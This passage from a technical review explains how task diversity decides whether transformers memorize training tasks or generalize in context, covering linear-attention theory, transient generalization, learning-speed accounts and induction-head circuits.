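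If a network is Bayesian with respect to its training set, more data on the same tasks should make it worse at new tasks, and only an enormous number of training tasks should help. Above the threshold, the experiments contradict both expectations. The claim that a network is Bayesian under some other prior is harder to refute, and it can't be tested until someone specifies the prior. When the prior is the Gaussian source, the networks' forecasts closely match what the claim implies.

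Close agreement between forecasts still leaves some doubt about the prior, especially when the network outputs a single number, as it did in this experiment. Aswadi and colleagues give an example with two unknown weights and one observation, the input (1, 1) with target 1. One prior is Gaussian, and under the other, most weights are expected to be zero. Both priors give (0.5, 0.5) as the best estimate of the weights and 0 as the best prediction for the input (1, −1). Under the Gaussian prior, the most likely targets for that input are around 0, whereas under the other they are two separate values on either side of 0, since probably only one of the weights is nonzero. When Aswadi and colleagues applied their sampling method to trained networks, the threshold was still there, so it is unlikely to be an artefact of comparing single predictions.

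### An exact solution for linear attention

Nobody can calculate in advance what a full transformer will learn from D tasks. Lu, Letey and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, did so for a much simpler network, a single attention layer without the softmax function or an MLP. In the simplified form that Letey (2025), in *Solvable Model of In-Context Learning Using Linear Attention*, presents, it predicts

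new target = x · Γc, with c = (1/t) Σ y x over the t examples

where x outside the sum is the new input. The vector c is a noisy estimate of the true w multiplied by the covariance matrix of the inputs. Γ is a matrix of d² numbers, the only ones that training adjusts. If Γ equals the inverse of the covariance matrix, the product Γc is approximately w and the prediction is correct.

The best Γ for a given training set has an explicit formula, so Lu and colleagues could average over random training sets and skip the training process. They let the dimension d grow while keeping the ratios t/d, D/d and N/d² fixed. The last ratio compares the number of training sequences with the number of entries in Γ. They obtained one formula for the error on stored tasks and another for the error on new tasks. Some steps of the derivation are not rigorous, but simulations with d around 100 agree with the formulas.

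The gap between the two errors measures how much the network depends on having seen a task before. Write κ for D/d. For very long contexts and very large training sets, the gap is

(1 − κ) × (1 + cρ/(1 + ρ)) if κ is below 1, and 0 if κ is above 1

Here ρ is the noise variance, on a scale where the noise-free target has variance 1, and c is now the fixed ratio of N/d² to t/d. The network stops depending on familiar tasks as soon as the number of tasks reaches the number of dimensions.

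Without noise, the gap is 1 − κ, which follows from geometry. Fifty random vectors in 100 dimensions span only a 50-dimensional subspace. On average, half of the squared length of a new weight vector lies outside that subspace. Training gives Γ no information about that part, so the network misses half of the target's variance. With 100 vectors, the span covers the whole space and the gap disappears.

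For finite contexts and training sets, the transition is smoother, and the gap eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/κ. Closing M's gap would take a number of tasks exponential in d. Lu and colleagues assumed that the tasks vary equally in all directions. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) drops this assumption and finds that the transition stays at κ = 1 for any distribution of test tasks.

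In eight dimensions, κ = 1 means eight tasks, whereas the main network of Raventós and colleagues needed thousands. Both thresholds are proportional to the dimension, but theirs is roughly 2,000 tasks per dimension or more. One reason is that linear attention cannot implement M. It uses a single matrix, Γ, for all contexts and has no exponential weighting to pick out one stored vector among many. It memorizes only by ignoring directions that no training task used. A transformer can still recognise individual tasks long after they span the whole space. The linear theory leaves out this competition between recognition and estimation. Linear attention also cannot perform ridge regression exactly, because ridge regression computes a new inverse for each context and Γ is the same for all.

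The theory also assumes training to completion on a fixed dataset, so it does not describe how behaviour changes during training. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) describes these changes and also finds that larger dimensions require more tasks.

Lu and colleagues tested their predictions on a transformer with two layers of softmax attention and MLPs, using 20, 40 and 80 dimensions. The three curves of the gap against D/d nearly coincided, as predicted, and the gap approached zero somewhat below κ = 1. This network therefore needed even fewer tasks than linear attention. However, its training set was much smaller. For d = 20, it had 4,000 sequences, each used thousands of times, compared with 128 million different sequences in the earlier experiment. With so few sequences per task, the network may not have been able to learn M, and the two thresholds are not directly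 comparable.

A model can get better at new tasks without losing much accuracy on old ones. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) studies targets that are nonlinear functions of one weighted sum of the inputs. As the number of training tasks rose, a learner with fixed features improved on new tasks but lost accuracy on the tasks it was trained on. A learner that could adapt its features also improved on new tasks, with little of that loss.

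### How much of the task space the training tasks cover

In all the results so far, diversity means the number of tasks, and the new tasks come from the same source as the stored ones. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, use diversity to mean the size of the region that the training tasks come from. Their tasks are weight vectors of length 1, which form the surface of a sphere. Training vectors come from a cap of the sphere, made up of all vectors within an angle φ of a fixed direction. The cap covers half the sphere when φ is 90° and the whole sphere when φ is 180°. In the main experiments, every training sequence uses a newly drawn vector, so D is effectively unlimited.

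Twelve transformers were each trained on ten-dimensional vectors from a cap of the sphere, with 50 examples per context. The caps ranged from 15° to 180°, and each network was tested on narrow bands all over the sphere. Networks with caps smaller than about 120° did well on new vectors inside their cap and worse outside it. From about 120° upwards, they did about equally well everywhere, including on vectors almost opposite the centre of the cap. With noise of variance 0.25 in the targets, the transition moved to about 135°.

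These networks still saw most of the task space. In ten dimensions, a 120° cap contains about 94% of the sphere's surface. Goddard and colleagues also found the transition near 120° in three dimensions, where the cap contains 75% of the surface, so the share of tasks at the transition changed with dimension while the angle did not. Changing the depth from 2 to 10 layers did not move the critical angle either, although depth did affect how many tasks the small network of Raventós and colleagues needed.

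With few examples in the context, networks below the transition predicted tasks inside their cap better than ordinary least squares (ridge regression without the penalty) because their prior was narrow. With long contexts, the network trained on the 15° cap did worse than least squares. Networks above the transition performed much like least squares at all context lengths.

For a task outside the cap, the best Bayesian predictor can do no better than choose the nearest vector inside it. Networks trained on caps of 45° or more did better than this on the opposite side of the sphere. Goddard and colleagues attribute this to the networks failing to learn the Bayesian solution, and leave open which prior would reproduce the result. This departure is less surprising than the one in the original experiment because, without noise, a long context from outside the cap never occurs in training, so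 extrapolating doesn't increase the network's training loss.

A further experiment varied both kinds of diversity in 480 networks, with D between 4 and 2,048. It produced three outcomes:

- With too few tasks, networks failed on new tasks both inside and outside the cap.
- With many tasks from a small cap, they handled new tasks inside the cap only.
- With many tasks from a large cap, they handled new tasks everywhere.

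The number of tasks a network needed to succeed outside the cap depended on the size of the cap. Goddard and colleagues counted a network as successful when its normalised error fell below 0.01. Raventós and colleagues used the reversal as their criterion instead, and this difference helps explain why 2,048 tasks could be enough for Goddard's networks.

The transition also occurs in tasks other than linear regression. It appeared near 135° when the network had to classify inputs into two groups. When the tasks were small neural networks, it appeared near 60° or 135°, depending on how the researchers sampled those networks' weights.

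### Which directions the training tasks span

Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026) use a third meaning of diversity in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*. They train on several families of regression tasks, each confined to its own subspace, a flat region through the origin with fewer dimensions than the whole space. They measure diversity by the number of directions that the families do not share.

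Suppose one family of tasks uses only the first input feature and another uses only the second. A task that uses both features has zero probability in training. Kwon and colleagues prove that the best linear attention network nevertheless solves it, given long enough contexts, and that the same holds for any task in the combined span of the families. A task that depends on a third feature is beyond it. If the test subspace is tilted out of the training span by an angle θ, the error approaches

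q sin²θ + σ²

where q is the number of dimensions in the span and σ² the unavoidable noise.

The error arises for the same reason as the 1 − κ in the theory of Lu and colleagues. With long contexts, Γ keeps the part of a weight vector that lies in the training span and deletes the rest. It treats each direction separately, so it cannot represent the rule that features one and two never occur together. The error is the average squared length of the deleted part, q sin²θ. For a span of ten dimensions and a tilt of 30°, that is 2.5 out of a possible 10.

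A GPT-2-style transformer could in principle learn such a rule, because it is not restricted to one matrix. Kwon and colleagues trained one on two five-dimensional families in a 20-dimensional space. With long contexts, its error fell nearly to zero for subspaces between the two families. Outside their span, the error settled at the value in the formula. The pattern also held for nonlinear functions, where transformers trained separately on three basic curves could predict mixtures of them.

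Partly overlapping families can also speed up learning. In a simplified analysis of linear attention, the network first learns the directions that the families share, since these occur more often, and then quickly learns the others. For two families, the main part of the training time falls by at most about 17% compared with a single family covering the same span. It does not fall if the families share no directions or all of them.

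The span cannot account for the 120° transition, although Kwon and colleagues present it as the explanation for the kind of generalization that Goddard and colleagues observed. Even a 15° cap contains vectors that span all ten dimensions, so linear attention with long contexts should generalize from it to the entire sphere, but the transformers did not. One relevant difference is that each Gaussian family contains the opposite of every weight vector in it, whereas a cap smaller than 90° contains no opposite pairs. A transformer trained on such a cap can learn that w always points in roughly one direction, a restriction that a single matrix Γ cannot express.

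## Why does the switch happen, and why can longer training undo it?

For any finite number of training tasks, the memorizing predictor M has a lower expected training loss than the generalizing predictor G. With 512 stored urns, 32 colours and sequences of 128 balls, M's total loss over a sequence is about 6 nats higher than that of a forecaster who knows the urn. G's is about 22 nats higher, so G is worse than M by about 0.13 nats per ball. Yet networks trained on mixtures like this often behave like G first. With more training, they may switch to M and lose their ability to handle new tasks, which is known as transient generalization.

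Limited capacity alone doesn't explain this sequence. A network too small to store 512 urns could learn many different poor approximations to M, so we would still need to explain why it learns G. And a network that eventually memorizes the urns evidently had enough capacity to store them.

### A trade-off between loss and complexity

Wurgaft and colleagues describe the network's forecast as a mixture of the two predictors:

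forecast = W × M(next | context) + (1 − W) × G(next | context)

They obtain the weight W from Bayes' rule, with M and G as the hypotheses and the training data as the evidence. The log odds are

log [W/(1 − W)] = γ N^(1−α) ΔL − ΔK

ΔL is the amount by which G's average loss on the training sequences exceeds M's. An ideal learner would gather evidence in proportion to N, the number of training sequences. Real networks learn less from each additional sequence, so the formula uses N^(1−α) instead of N, and γ sets the scale.

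The other term, ΔK, penalises complexity. It equals log 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β), where K is the length of the shortest computer program that implements a predictor. M's program must include a table of all D tasks, so it grows with D, while G's stays the same length. Early in training, this penalty outweighs the evidence term and the network behaves like G. The evidence term keeps growing until it exceeds the penalty, and the network eventually behaves like M.

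The two predictors have equal weight when

N* = [ΔK / (γ ΔL)]^(1/(1−α))

More tasks increase ΔK and usually reduce ΔL, because a large collection of stored tasks resembles the source distribution. If α were 1/2, for example, doubling ΔK and halving ΔL would multiply N* by 16. The time to memorization should therefore grow faster than the number of tasks.

Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on 72 combinations of task type, network width, context length and task dimension, with 11 training runs per combination, each using a different value of D. They fitted the three parameters α, β and γ to the networks' forecasts at 80% of the combinations of D and training time, and kept the rest for testing. The average fit was close in all three settings: an R² of 0.97 in linear regression, 92% agreement in classification and a rank correlation of 0.97 for urns. Without α, the formula predicted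 memorization that was too fast, and without β it penalized complexity too heavily. Networks with wider MLPs memorized more readily, and their fitted β was correspondingly lower.

To check how N* grows, they trained on 256 urns for 2 million steps and on 512 urns for 10 million. The time to memorization did grow faster than D, but the last two measured points departed from the predicted curve because memorization had slowed.

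The weakest part of the account is its measure of complexity. Nobody can compute the shortest program for a predictor, so the researchers compressed the code and data for M and G and used the file sizes. But an operation that takes one line of Python may be hard for a transformer to learn, and one that takes many lines may be easy. In three classification conditions, the files for M and G were about equally large at low diversity, but the networks clearly preferred M, so the researchers multiplied G's file size by five to get a good fit. The close fits are better evidence for the shape of the formula than for simplicity as the cause.

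### Should the weight change with the prompt?

In this formula, the weight W depends on D and the amount of training, and is the same for every prompt. An ideal learner that was unsure whether its current task was stored or new would revise W as it read the prompt.

Let p be the probability, before any context, that the task is a stored one. Write M(context) for the probability that M gives to the whole context, which is the product of its forecasts for each token, and define G(context) in the same way. Bayes' rule gives

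odds that the task is stored = [p/(1 − p)] × M(context)/G(context)

Each token therefore adds log M(token) − log G(token) to the log odds. The next forecast mixes M and G with the updated weight.

Suppose the two stored coins have biases of 0.2 and 0.8, and p, the prior probability of a stored coin, is 0.9. A result of 11 heads in 20 tosses is about 12 times as likely with a new coin as with a stored one. This reduces the odds of a stored coin from 9:1 to about 0.74:1, so the ideal learner gives the stored coins a weight of 43% and predicts heads with probability 0.64. With a fixed weight of 0.9, the prediction would be 0.74. If the coin's true bias is 0.55, the fixed-weight prediction is still about 0.775 after 1,000 tosses, while the ideal learner's is close to 0.55.

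The update also works in the other direction. For the 512 urns above, a sequence of 128 balls from a stored urn gives about 16 nats of evidence for M. That multiplies the odds by several million, so even a learner that began with p at 1% would end up almost certain that the urn was stored.

Keeping G available in this way adds very little loss. By the argument that limits M's total regret to log D, the mixture's total loss exceeds M's by at most −log p, which is 0.01 nats for the whole sequence when p is 0.99. On new urns, the same argument limits the mixture's extra loss relative to G to 4.6 nats per sequence, or 0.04 nats per ball over 128 balls. A network could therefore memorize its training tasks and still generalize well.

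Trained networks don't reliably behave like the ideal mixture. The transformer that Cagnetta and Christensen trained on 32 urns did worse than uniform guessing on new urns, which the ideal mixture would have avoided. New tasks never occur in training, so retaining G or learning when to use it barely lowers the loss.

Wurgaft and colleagues used only sequences from stored tasks, so their fits can't show whether W stays fixed within a prompt. Late in such a sequence, M and G make similar forecasts, so a change in W would have little effect on the fit.

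### Complexity measured inside the network

*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* proposes a similar trade-off but estimates complexity from the trained weights. Its two-layer transformers learned eight-dimensional linear regression from 16 examples per context, with the following results:

| Training tasks | Error on new tasks during training | Behaviour at the end |
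|---|---|---|
| 6 and 8 | Falls part of the way to ridge regression's, then rises | M |
| 16 to 128 | Falls towards ridge regression's, then rises to M's | M |
| 182 and 256 | Falls, then rises part of the way | Between M and ridge regression |
| 362 and above | Falls and stays low | Ridge regression |

The researchers also traced the networks' development without using M or G as reference points. They recorded every network's predictions on the same 512 sequences throughout training, then found the main directions in which those predictions varied. The second most important direction corresponded to the difference between M and ridge regression. Networks trained on few tasks moved straight towards M. As D approached the threshold, their paths curved more and more towards ridge regression before turning back.

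The explanation comes from singular learning theory, which studies statistical models where many settings of the weights give the same predictions. For an ideally Bayesian learner, the log probability of the region around a good setting after N training sequences is approximately, up to a shared constant,

−(N × loss + λ log N)

The number λ, the local learning coefficient, acts as an effective count of parameters. It is low when many nearby settings work almost as well, because the region then has more volume. The learner prefers the region that implements G until

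N / log N > (λ_M − λ_G) / (loss_G − loss_M)

Suppose M needs 100 more effective parameters and has a loss advantage of 0.01. The preference then changes at about 117,000 sequences. If the advantage is only 0.005, it changes at about 248,000.

The researchers estimated λ by making small random changes to the trained weights and measuring how much the loss increased. The results partly agree with the theory. As D rose, M's loss advantage shrank, and the λ of the networks that ended up at M increased, passing the value for ridge regression at about the diversity where transient generalization began. But above 32 tasks the estimate stopped rising, even though M has more to store, which may mean that these networks only approximated M. Above the threshold no network reached M, so M's complexity can't be measured there.

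Measurements during training are also mixed. In some networks, λ jumped at about the time the error on new tasks started to rise, as expected if the network were switching to a more complex solution. At higher diversities the jump was small or absent, though a general fall in λ late in training may have hidden it.

### How much data each predictor needs

Cagnetta and Christensen calculate for urns how much data each predictor requires, without fitting any parameters to the networks. Their reference for memorization is an ideal learner that knows there are D urns but must learn the proportions from N training sequences. Suppose it can tell which sequences came from the same urn. It then has about NT/D balls per urn. Putting that number in place of t in G's regret, (V − 1)/(2t), gives an excess loss over M of

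D(V − 1)/(2NT)

So memorization requires many more training tokens than there are proportions to learn.

G's rule needs no table of urns. Its forecast is proportional to the colour counts plus one, and a learner can find it by fitting a linear map from counts to forecasts. This map has about V² numbers, which costs about V²/(2NT) nats. The rule becomes worth learning once that cost is smaller than g, the average amount by which G beats uniform guessing. This happens at about

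N = V²/(2Tg)

The number of urns does not appear in this expression, so greater diversity delays memorization without delaying generalization.

For V = 32, D = 512 and T = 128, g is about 0.23 nats, and G's rule becomes worthwhile after about 17 sequences. The formula for the excess loss from memorizing gives 62/N nats. This loss shrinks on a scale of DV/T, or 128 sequences, but memorization has barely begun by then, because 128 sequences include only about 113 of the 512 urns on average. The formula is accurate only for much larger N. At N = 128, it gives an excess of 0.48 nats, which would be worse than uniform guessing. If we extrapolate it anyway, the excess falls below G's disadvantage of 0.13 nats at roughly 500 sequences, or about one per urn, and is 0.005 nats by 12,800 sequences. G's rule becomes worthwhile clearly before memorization does only if D is well above V/(2g), which is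 about 70 here.

Cagnetta and Christensen compared these predictions with one-layer transformers trained on fixed datasets of different sizes. They searched for the best network width, learning rate, batch size and training length in each case, and averaged four runs. For memorization, they used the checkpoint with the lowest loss on fresh sequences from the stored urns. The loss curves for different numbers of urns and colours coincided when plotted against NT/(DV), and the remaining excess loss fell in inverse proportion to the amount of data, as predicted.

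The loss on new urns first fell on a scale that did not depend on D, then rose steeply once the number of training tokens reached about DV. With 512 urns and 32 colours, the losses on stored and new urns fell together towards G's level before separating.

The transformers also needed only a number of samples proportional to D, whereas a classical method that reconstructs the urns from how often pairs of colours occur together needs a number proportional to D².

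The theory's explanation of why G comes first is less secure, because it assumes a learner that fits linear maps from counts, and no one has proved that a transformer learns this way. The networks could also reuse each dataset many times, so increasing N in the curves shows the effect of more data, not of longer training on the same data. The data needed for memorization can therefore grow in proportion to D while training time grows faster than D.

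The switch can take much longer than the amount of data needed would suggest. Wurgaft and colleagues used 8 colours, 256 urns and 128 balls per sequence, which makes DV/T only 16 sequences. Yet they extended training to 2 million steps of 64 fresh sequences each to observe the switch. A shortage of data can't explain such a long delay, so the limiting factor must be how quickly gradient descent turns the data into stored tasks.

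### A race between recall and copying

*Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization* (Nguyen and Reddy, 2024) studies learning speed in a noise-free version of the item-labelling task. Each of D random items has a fixed label, +1 or −1, which the network can recall from training or copy from a context of 100 labelled items. The transformer, with one attention layer followed by an MLP, relied on recall when D was far below 10,000 and on copying when D was far above it.

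One explanation uses a simplified model in which the MLP handles recall, attention handles copying, and the two add their scores. The two parts affect each other only through the errors that remain, so as the MLP learns the labels, fewer errors are left to train the attention layer.

Two numbers describe the attention layer: a, how strongly it focuses on the matching item, and c, how strongly the copied label affects the answer. With τ for training time, they change at the rates

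dc/dτ = (r/T)(e^a − kc)

da/dτ = (r/T) c e^a

Here T is the number of items in the context, r is the average probability that the MLP gives to the wrong label, and k is a number between 0 and 1 that also depends on the MLP. Learning is slow at first because the matching item gets only about 1/T of the attention. It then accelerates, since a and c each grow faster as the other gets larger. If the MLP learns nothing, learning to copy takes a time of about √(2π) × T × e^(−a₀), where a₀ is the small starting value of a. If the MLP memorizes the labels before then, r falls to zero and the network never learns to copy.

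Nguyen and Reddy trained MLPs separately on 500 to 50,000 items and found that the time to memorize D items grew roughly as D^0.7. The time to learn copying is proportional to the context length T, so the threshold should be proportional to T^(1/0.7), or T^1.43. They measured an exponent of 1.41 in the full transformer. Doubling the context length therefore raises the threshold by a factor of about 2.7. The MLPs could memorize collections several times larger than the threshold, so limited capacity does not explain the switch in this network.

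Because the dependence on a₀ is exponential, chance should affect the outcome near the threshold. In about 250 runs with different random starting weights, most networks either learned to copy early or did not learn to copy within about 450,000 steps.

By chance, one label in a context is usually a little more common than the other, and the correct answer is slightly more likely to be the common one. This gives the attention layer an initial push towards using the context labels. In a further test, Nguyen and Reddy removed this imbalance by putting exactly 50 of each label in every context, and many more networks failed to learn copying.

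Once a network has learned to copy, few errors remain and memorization continues much more slowly. In the simplified model, continued memorization alone does not undo generalization, because c keeps growing. Copying fades only if training penalises large attention weights. The penalty then shrinks c as the MLP makes copying less useful. Copying also faded in the full transformer when the penalty was heavier on the attention layer than on the MLP.

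This need for a penalty makes sense because the context contains an exact copy of the item, so both methods can bring the loss close to zero. With urns, M is strictly better, so the switch lowers the loss even without a penalty. The simplified model also assumes that recall and copying use separate parts of the network, which may not be true of other transformers.

### How stored and contextual solutions interact

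A network can rely on stored knowledge for some inputs and on context for others. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analyses a model with a gate that selects either a stored or a contextual predictor for each input. The stored predictor improves each time an item appears in training. With two possible labels, its excess loss after n appearances is roughly log n/(2n). The contextual predictor averages the labels in the context, giving more weight to similar items. There is a limit to how much weight it can put on the relevant items, so the irrelevant labels leave an error that more training cannot remove.

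In one of their examples, with eight labelled items in the context and one irrelevant label, this error is at least about 0.02 nats. If labels are nearly deterministic, recall gives a lower error than using the context once an item has appeared roughly a hundred times. Common items reach that point sooner than rare ones, so the same network can recall common items while using the context for rare ones. With enough training, the rare items reach it too, and contextual learning can disappear.

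Transformers trained on synthetic data and on images of handwritten characters behaved as this model predicts. The model doesn't determine what happens when the stored and contextual predictors can be equally accurate. In some of Chan and colleagues' experiments on such cases, contextual learning lasted, and in others the two methods coexisted. They also found that fine-tuning Gemini Nano, a small Google language model, to memorize certain data could weaken its ability to learn from context.

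Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) found that competition is only part of the relationship between using the context and relying on training. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, they trained a two-layer transformer without MLPs on 12,800 classes of handwritten characters, each with a fixed label. The context showed two labelled images, one of them from the same class as the image to classify. They tested which method the network used by swapping the two labels in the context. A network that uses the context then gives the swapped label, while one that relies on training gives the original.

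Contextual learning dominated early in training. Both methods were present between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, and then the stored associations dominated. But the final method still depended on the context. The network performed barely above chance when the correct label was missing from the context. When the label was there but attached to the wrong image, the network chose correctly 98.7% of the time. It had learned which label belonged to each image but could only select from the labels in the context. Singh and colleagues call this context-constrained in-weights learning.

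Under both the early and late methods, the second layer copied a label from the context, and the first layer determined which label it copied. The first layer's heads initially passed each image's information to the label that followed it, and later attended mostly to their own position. Giving earlier versions of the network the second layer from the end of training hardly changed the network's behaviour, except in the initial phase before that layer had formed. When the researchers froze the first layer at some point in training, the shift between methods stopped there.

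As the final method slowly developed, it also helped contextual learning appear, because both needed the second-layer mechanism. Singh and colleagues found that contextual learning did not emerge quickly on its own in this setting. The shared mechanism conflicts with Nguyen and Reddy's assumption of independent parts, but the architectures differ. An MLP can store labels without help from attention, whereas a network without MLPs has to use attention heads both to store labels and to learn from context.

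In the original experiment, the matching image in the context was usually a different drawing of the same character. When Singh and colleagues used the identical image instead, the late preference for stored associations disappeared and the network continued to learn from context.

### Is generalization at high diversity permanent?

Raventós and colleagues found that more training above their diversity threshold moved networks closer to ridge regression, which suggests that generalization lasts. Wurgaft and colleagues dispute this conclusion. In their regression experiments with 256 and 512 tasks, the networks did move closer to G, but they approached M even faster. The researchers measured this with a relative distance, which is 0 for G and 1 for M:

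relative distance = 1/2 + [distance to G − distance to M] / [2 × distance between G and M]

Suppose M and G are 10 units apart, and a network starts 10 units from G and 12 from M. If it finishes 6 units from G and 5 from M, it has moved closer to both, but its relative distance has risen from 0.40 to 0.55. Both distances can shrink because training also removes errors unrelated to the choice between M and G.

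The relative distance better shows which predictor the network is moving towards, but a rising trend doesn't guarantee that the network will reach that predictor. Some of the runs by Wurgaft and colleagues levelled off before they reached M, contrary to their formula. Gradually lowering the learning rate brought some networks closer to M, but not reliably. In one regression setting, it worked when the learning rate rose over the first 500 steps and failed when it rose over the first 5,000. In their formula, N* can also become practically infinite when there are so many tasks that M and G make nearly the same predictions.

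Cagnetta and Christensen conclude that the loss of generalization is inevitable as the dataset grows, unless something limits the network's size or training. This follows if the network keeps approaching the lowest possible loss, as their carefully tuned networks did at every diversity they tested. The Bayesian theory in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* also predicts an eventual switch at every diversity, but the paper's networks trained on 362 or more tasks stayed with ridge regression. Too little training probably doesn't explain this, because networks just below the threshold began to switch well before training ended. Smaller networks had slightly lower thresholds, so limited capacity may contribute. Networks may also become less able to change late in training, since many internal weights in similar transformers had collapsed towards zero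 by then.

Whether generalization lasts depends partly on the task. If the context can give a perfect answer, as it can when it contains a labelled image identical to the query, M has no advantage in loss and generalization can last indefinitely. For urns and noisy regression, M's loss is slightly lower at any finite diversity, so a flexible enough network with unlimited training should eventually switch to M. None of these studies shows that switch in a regression network trained on tens of thousands of tasks. The longest run lasted 10 million steps but used only 512 urns.

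## Which circuits carry out the two strategies?

A circuit is a set of connected parts of a network that together carry out one computation. Researchers understand these circuits best for Markov chains, where a transformer with only two layers can learn both to memorize and to generalize. Each task is a table of transition probabilities. Unlike with urns, the order of the symbols matters, so the network also has a choice between using only how often each symbol occurs and using which symbol follows which.

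### Four strategies for one context

Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, introduced this task with chains of two or three symbols. They drew a new chain for every training sequence, so there was no fixed set to memorize. Their two-layer transformers, which had no MLPs, learned in stages. At first they gave every symbol the same probability. Then they forecast each symbol according to its frequency in the context. After a long plateau they changed abruptly to the correct rule, which gives a candidate symbol the probability

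(m + 1) / (n + V)

where n is the number of earlier moves out of the current symbol and m is the number of those that led to the candidate. A one-layer transformer never made this last change. The frequency stage seems to have slowed the others down, because networks learned the correct rule much faster from chains whose symbol frequencies were uninformative.

*Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (Park, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) instead used a fixed set of D chains, with D between 4 and 2,048. This added the choice between memorizing and generalizing, for four strategies in all.

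A small example shows how the four strategies differ. Suppose there are three symbols, X, Y and Z, and two stored chains. The forward chain moves from X to Y, from Y to Z and from Z to X, each with probability 0.6. The backward chain moves the opposite way with probability 0.6. Each chain repeats the current symbol with probability 0.2 and moves in the other direction with probability 0.2. The context is Y Z X Z X Z X, and the strategies forecast the next symbol as follows.

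| Strategy | Evidence used | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-symbol generalizing | X and Z occurred three times each, Y once | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Pair generalizing | Z followed X both times | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Single-symbol memorizing | None, since both chains produce all symbols equally often | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Pair memorizing | Four forward moves and two backward moves | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.24 |

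Each forward move multiplies the odds of the forward chain by 3, and each backward move divides them by 3. The pair-memorizing predictor therefore gives the forward chain odds of 9 to 1 and predicts Y. The pair-generalizing predictor uses only the two moves out of X. Both led to Z, so it predicts Z.

Pair memorizing needs less context than pair generalizing because every move helps identify the chain. Gibson, Cui and Reddy, in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, calculated the ideal predictors' losses for 128 stored chains of ten symbols. The pair-memorizing predictor was close to its final loss after about 100 symbols, while the pair-generalizing one needed about 10,000 to reach a comparable loss.

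Park and colleagues used two tests to tell which strategy a network was following. They shuffled the context, which harms a forecast only if it depends on the symbols' order. They also gave the network sequences from new chains and checked whether its forecasts were closer to the training chains than to another random set of chains. The results divided their networks into four regions, one for each strategy, according to D and the amount of training. A weighted average of the four ideal forecasts matched the networks' output almost perfectly.

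These tests describe behaviour but don't show how the network produces it. Preliminary evidence comes from Park and colleagues, who could reconstruct the stored tables from MLP neurons when the network was memorizing, but not when it was generalizing from pairs.

### The generalizing circuit

Gibson and colleagues traced all four strategies in a two-layer transformer with one attention head and one MLP per layer. The chains had ten symbols, the sequences were 256 symbols long, and the residual stream had 64 dimensions. Early in training, nearly every network generalized from single symbols. The first attention layer averaged the symbols in the context, and the first MLP converted the average into a prediction.

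With enough training chains, the networks then switched abruptly to an induction head, a circuit that finds earlier occurrences of the current symbol and reads what followed them. On the context Y Z X Z X Z X, it works like this:

1. At every position, the first attention layer copies the previous symbol into a separate part of the residual stream. Positions 4 and 6 now both hold "Z, after X".
2. At the last position, the second attention layer compares the current symbol, X, with the stored previous symbol at every position. Only positions 4 and 6 match, so each receives half of the attention.
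3. The layer averages the symbols at the matching positions. Both are Z, so the average is 100% Z.
4. The second MLP turns this average into scores for the three symbols.

Two observations are too few to justify a forecast of 100%, and the correct rule gives 60%. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues, 2026) shows how attention alone can make this correction if every sequence begins with a special marker. The marker's code is an even mixture of all the symbols, and the second attention layer gives it V times as much weight as one match. In the example, the marker gets three-fifths of the attention and each match gets one-fifth, so the average is 20% X, 20% Y and 60% Z, as the rule requires.

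D'Angelo and colleagues trained transformers on chains in which the next of five symbols depends on the previous two. With the marker, the second layer attended to the marker and to positions where both previous symbols matched, and the model's predictions were close to optimal. Without the marker, the layer also gave some weight to positions where only one matched. This has a similar effect because it mixes in evidence from loosely related parts of the context.

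The second attention layer in Gibson and colleagues' network compared outputs of the first MLP, whereas in the textbook circuit it compares the symbols directly. The resulting computation was the same.

### Why the induction head appears abruptly

Copying the previous symbol helps only if the second layer uses the copy, and the second layer has nothing to match without it. Early in training, the benefit is therefore roughly proportional to the strength of the copying multiplied by the strength of the matching, so a network that does neither gets almost no signal to learn them.

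To study how training escapes from this state, Gibson and colleagues reduced the transformer to a model with eight parameters and a set of position weights. They found that two weak correlations in the data help it escape. The first is that a random chain returns to the symbol it was at two steps earlier slightly more often than it would if its moves were independent. Summed over ten symbols, the two-step return probabilities average 1.08 instead of 1. Giving the previous symbol a little extra attention therefore improves even a forecast based on single symbols. The second correlation favours matching in the second layer. The attention to the previous symbol and the matching both strengthen slowly until the softmax magnifies their effect, and then the loss drops sharply.

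The researchers checked this by redrawing the second-to-last symbol of each sequence, which removes the first correlation. Attention to the previous symbol then grew with the square of training time, as predicted, instead of in direct proportion to it. The theory also predicts that an induction head takes longer to form when sequences are longer. This held in a fuller network trained by plain gradient descent, but not with the type of position code that the main transformer uses.

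### The memorizing circuit

When a network memorizes from pairs, its first attention layer also copies the previous symbol, but the later steps are different:

1. The first MLP encodes each pair of neighbouring symbols as a vector.
2. The second attention layer spreads its attention over the whole context and averages these vectors. The average is the task vector, an internal summary of which chain produced the context.
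3. The second MLP combines the task vector with the current symbol and produces the forecast, using the tables stored in its weights.

In symbols, if λ is the encoder and ψ the decoder,

task vector = (1/t) Σ λ(previous symbol, symbol)

forecast = ψ(current symbol, task vector)

For the two stored chains in the example, the task vector needs only one number. The encoder could assign log 3 to a forward pair, −log 3 to a backward pair and 0 to a repeat. With four forward pairs and two backward ones, the average is (2/6) × log 3, or about 0.37. Multiplying it by the six pairs gives log 9, the correct log odds. As with urns, the average leaves out the number of pairs, which an exact decoder would need from elsewhere. The decoder then looks up each chain's probability of Y after X and averages the two with weights 0.9 and 0.1, which gives 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.56.

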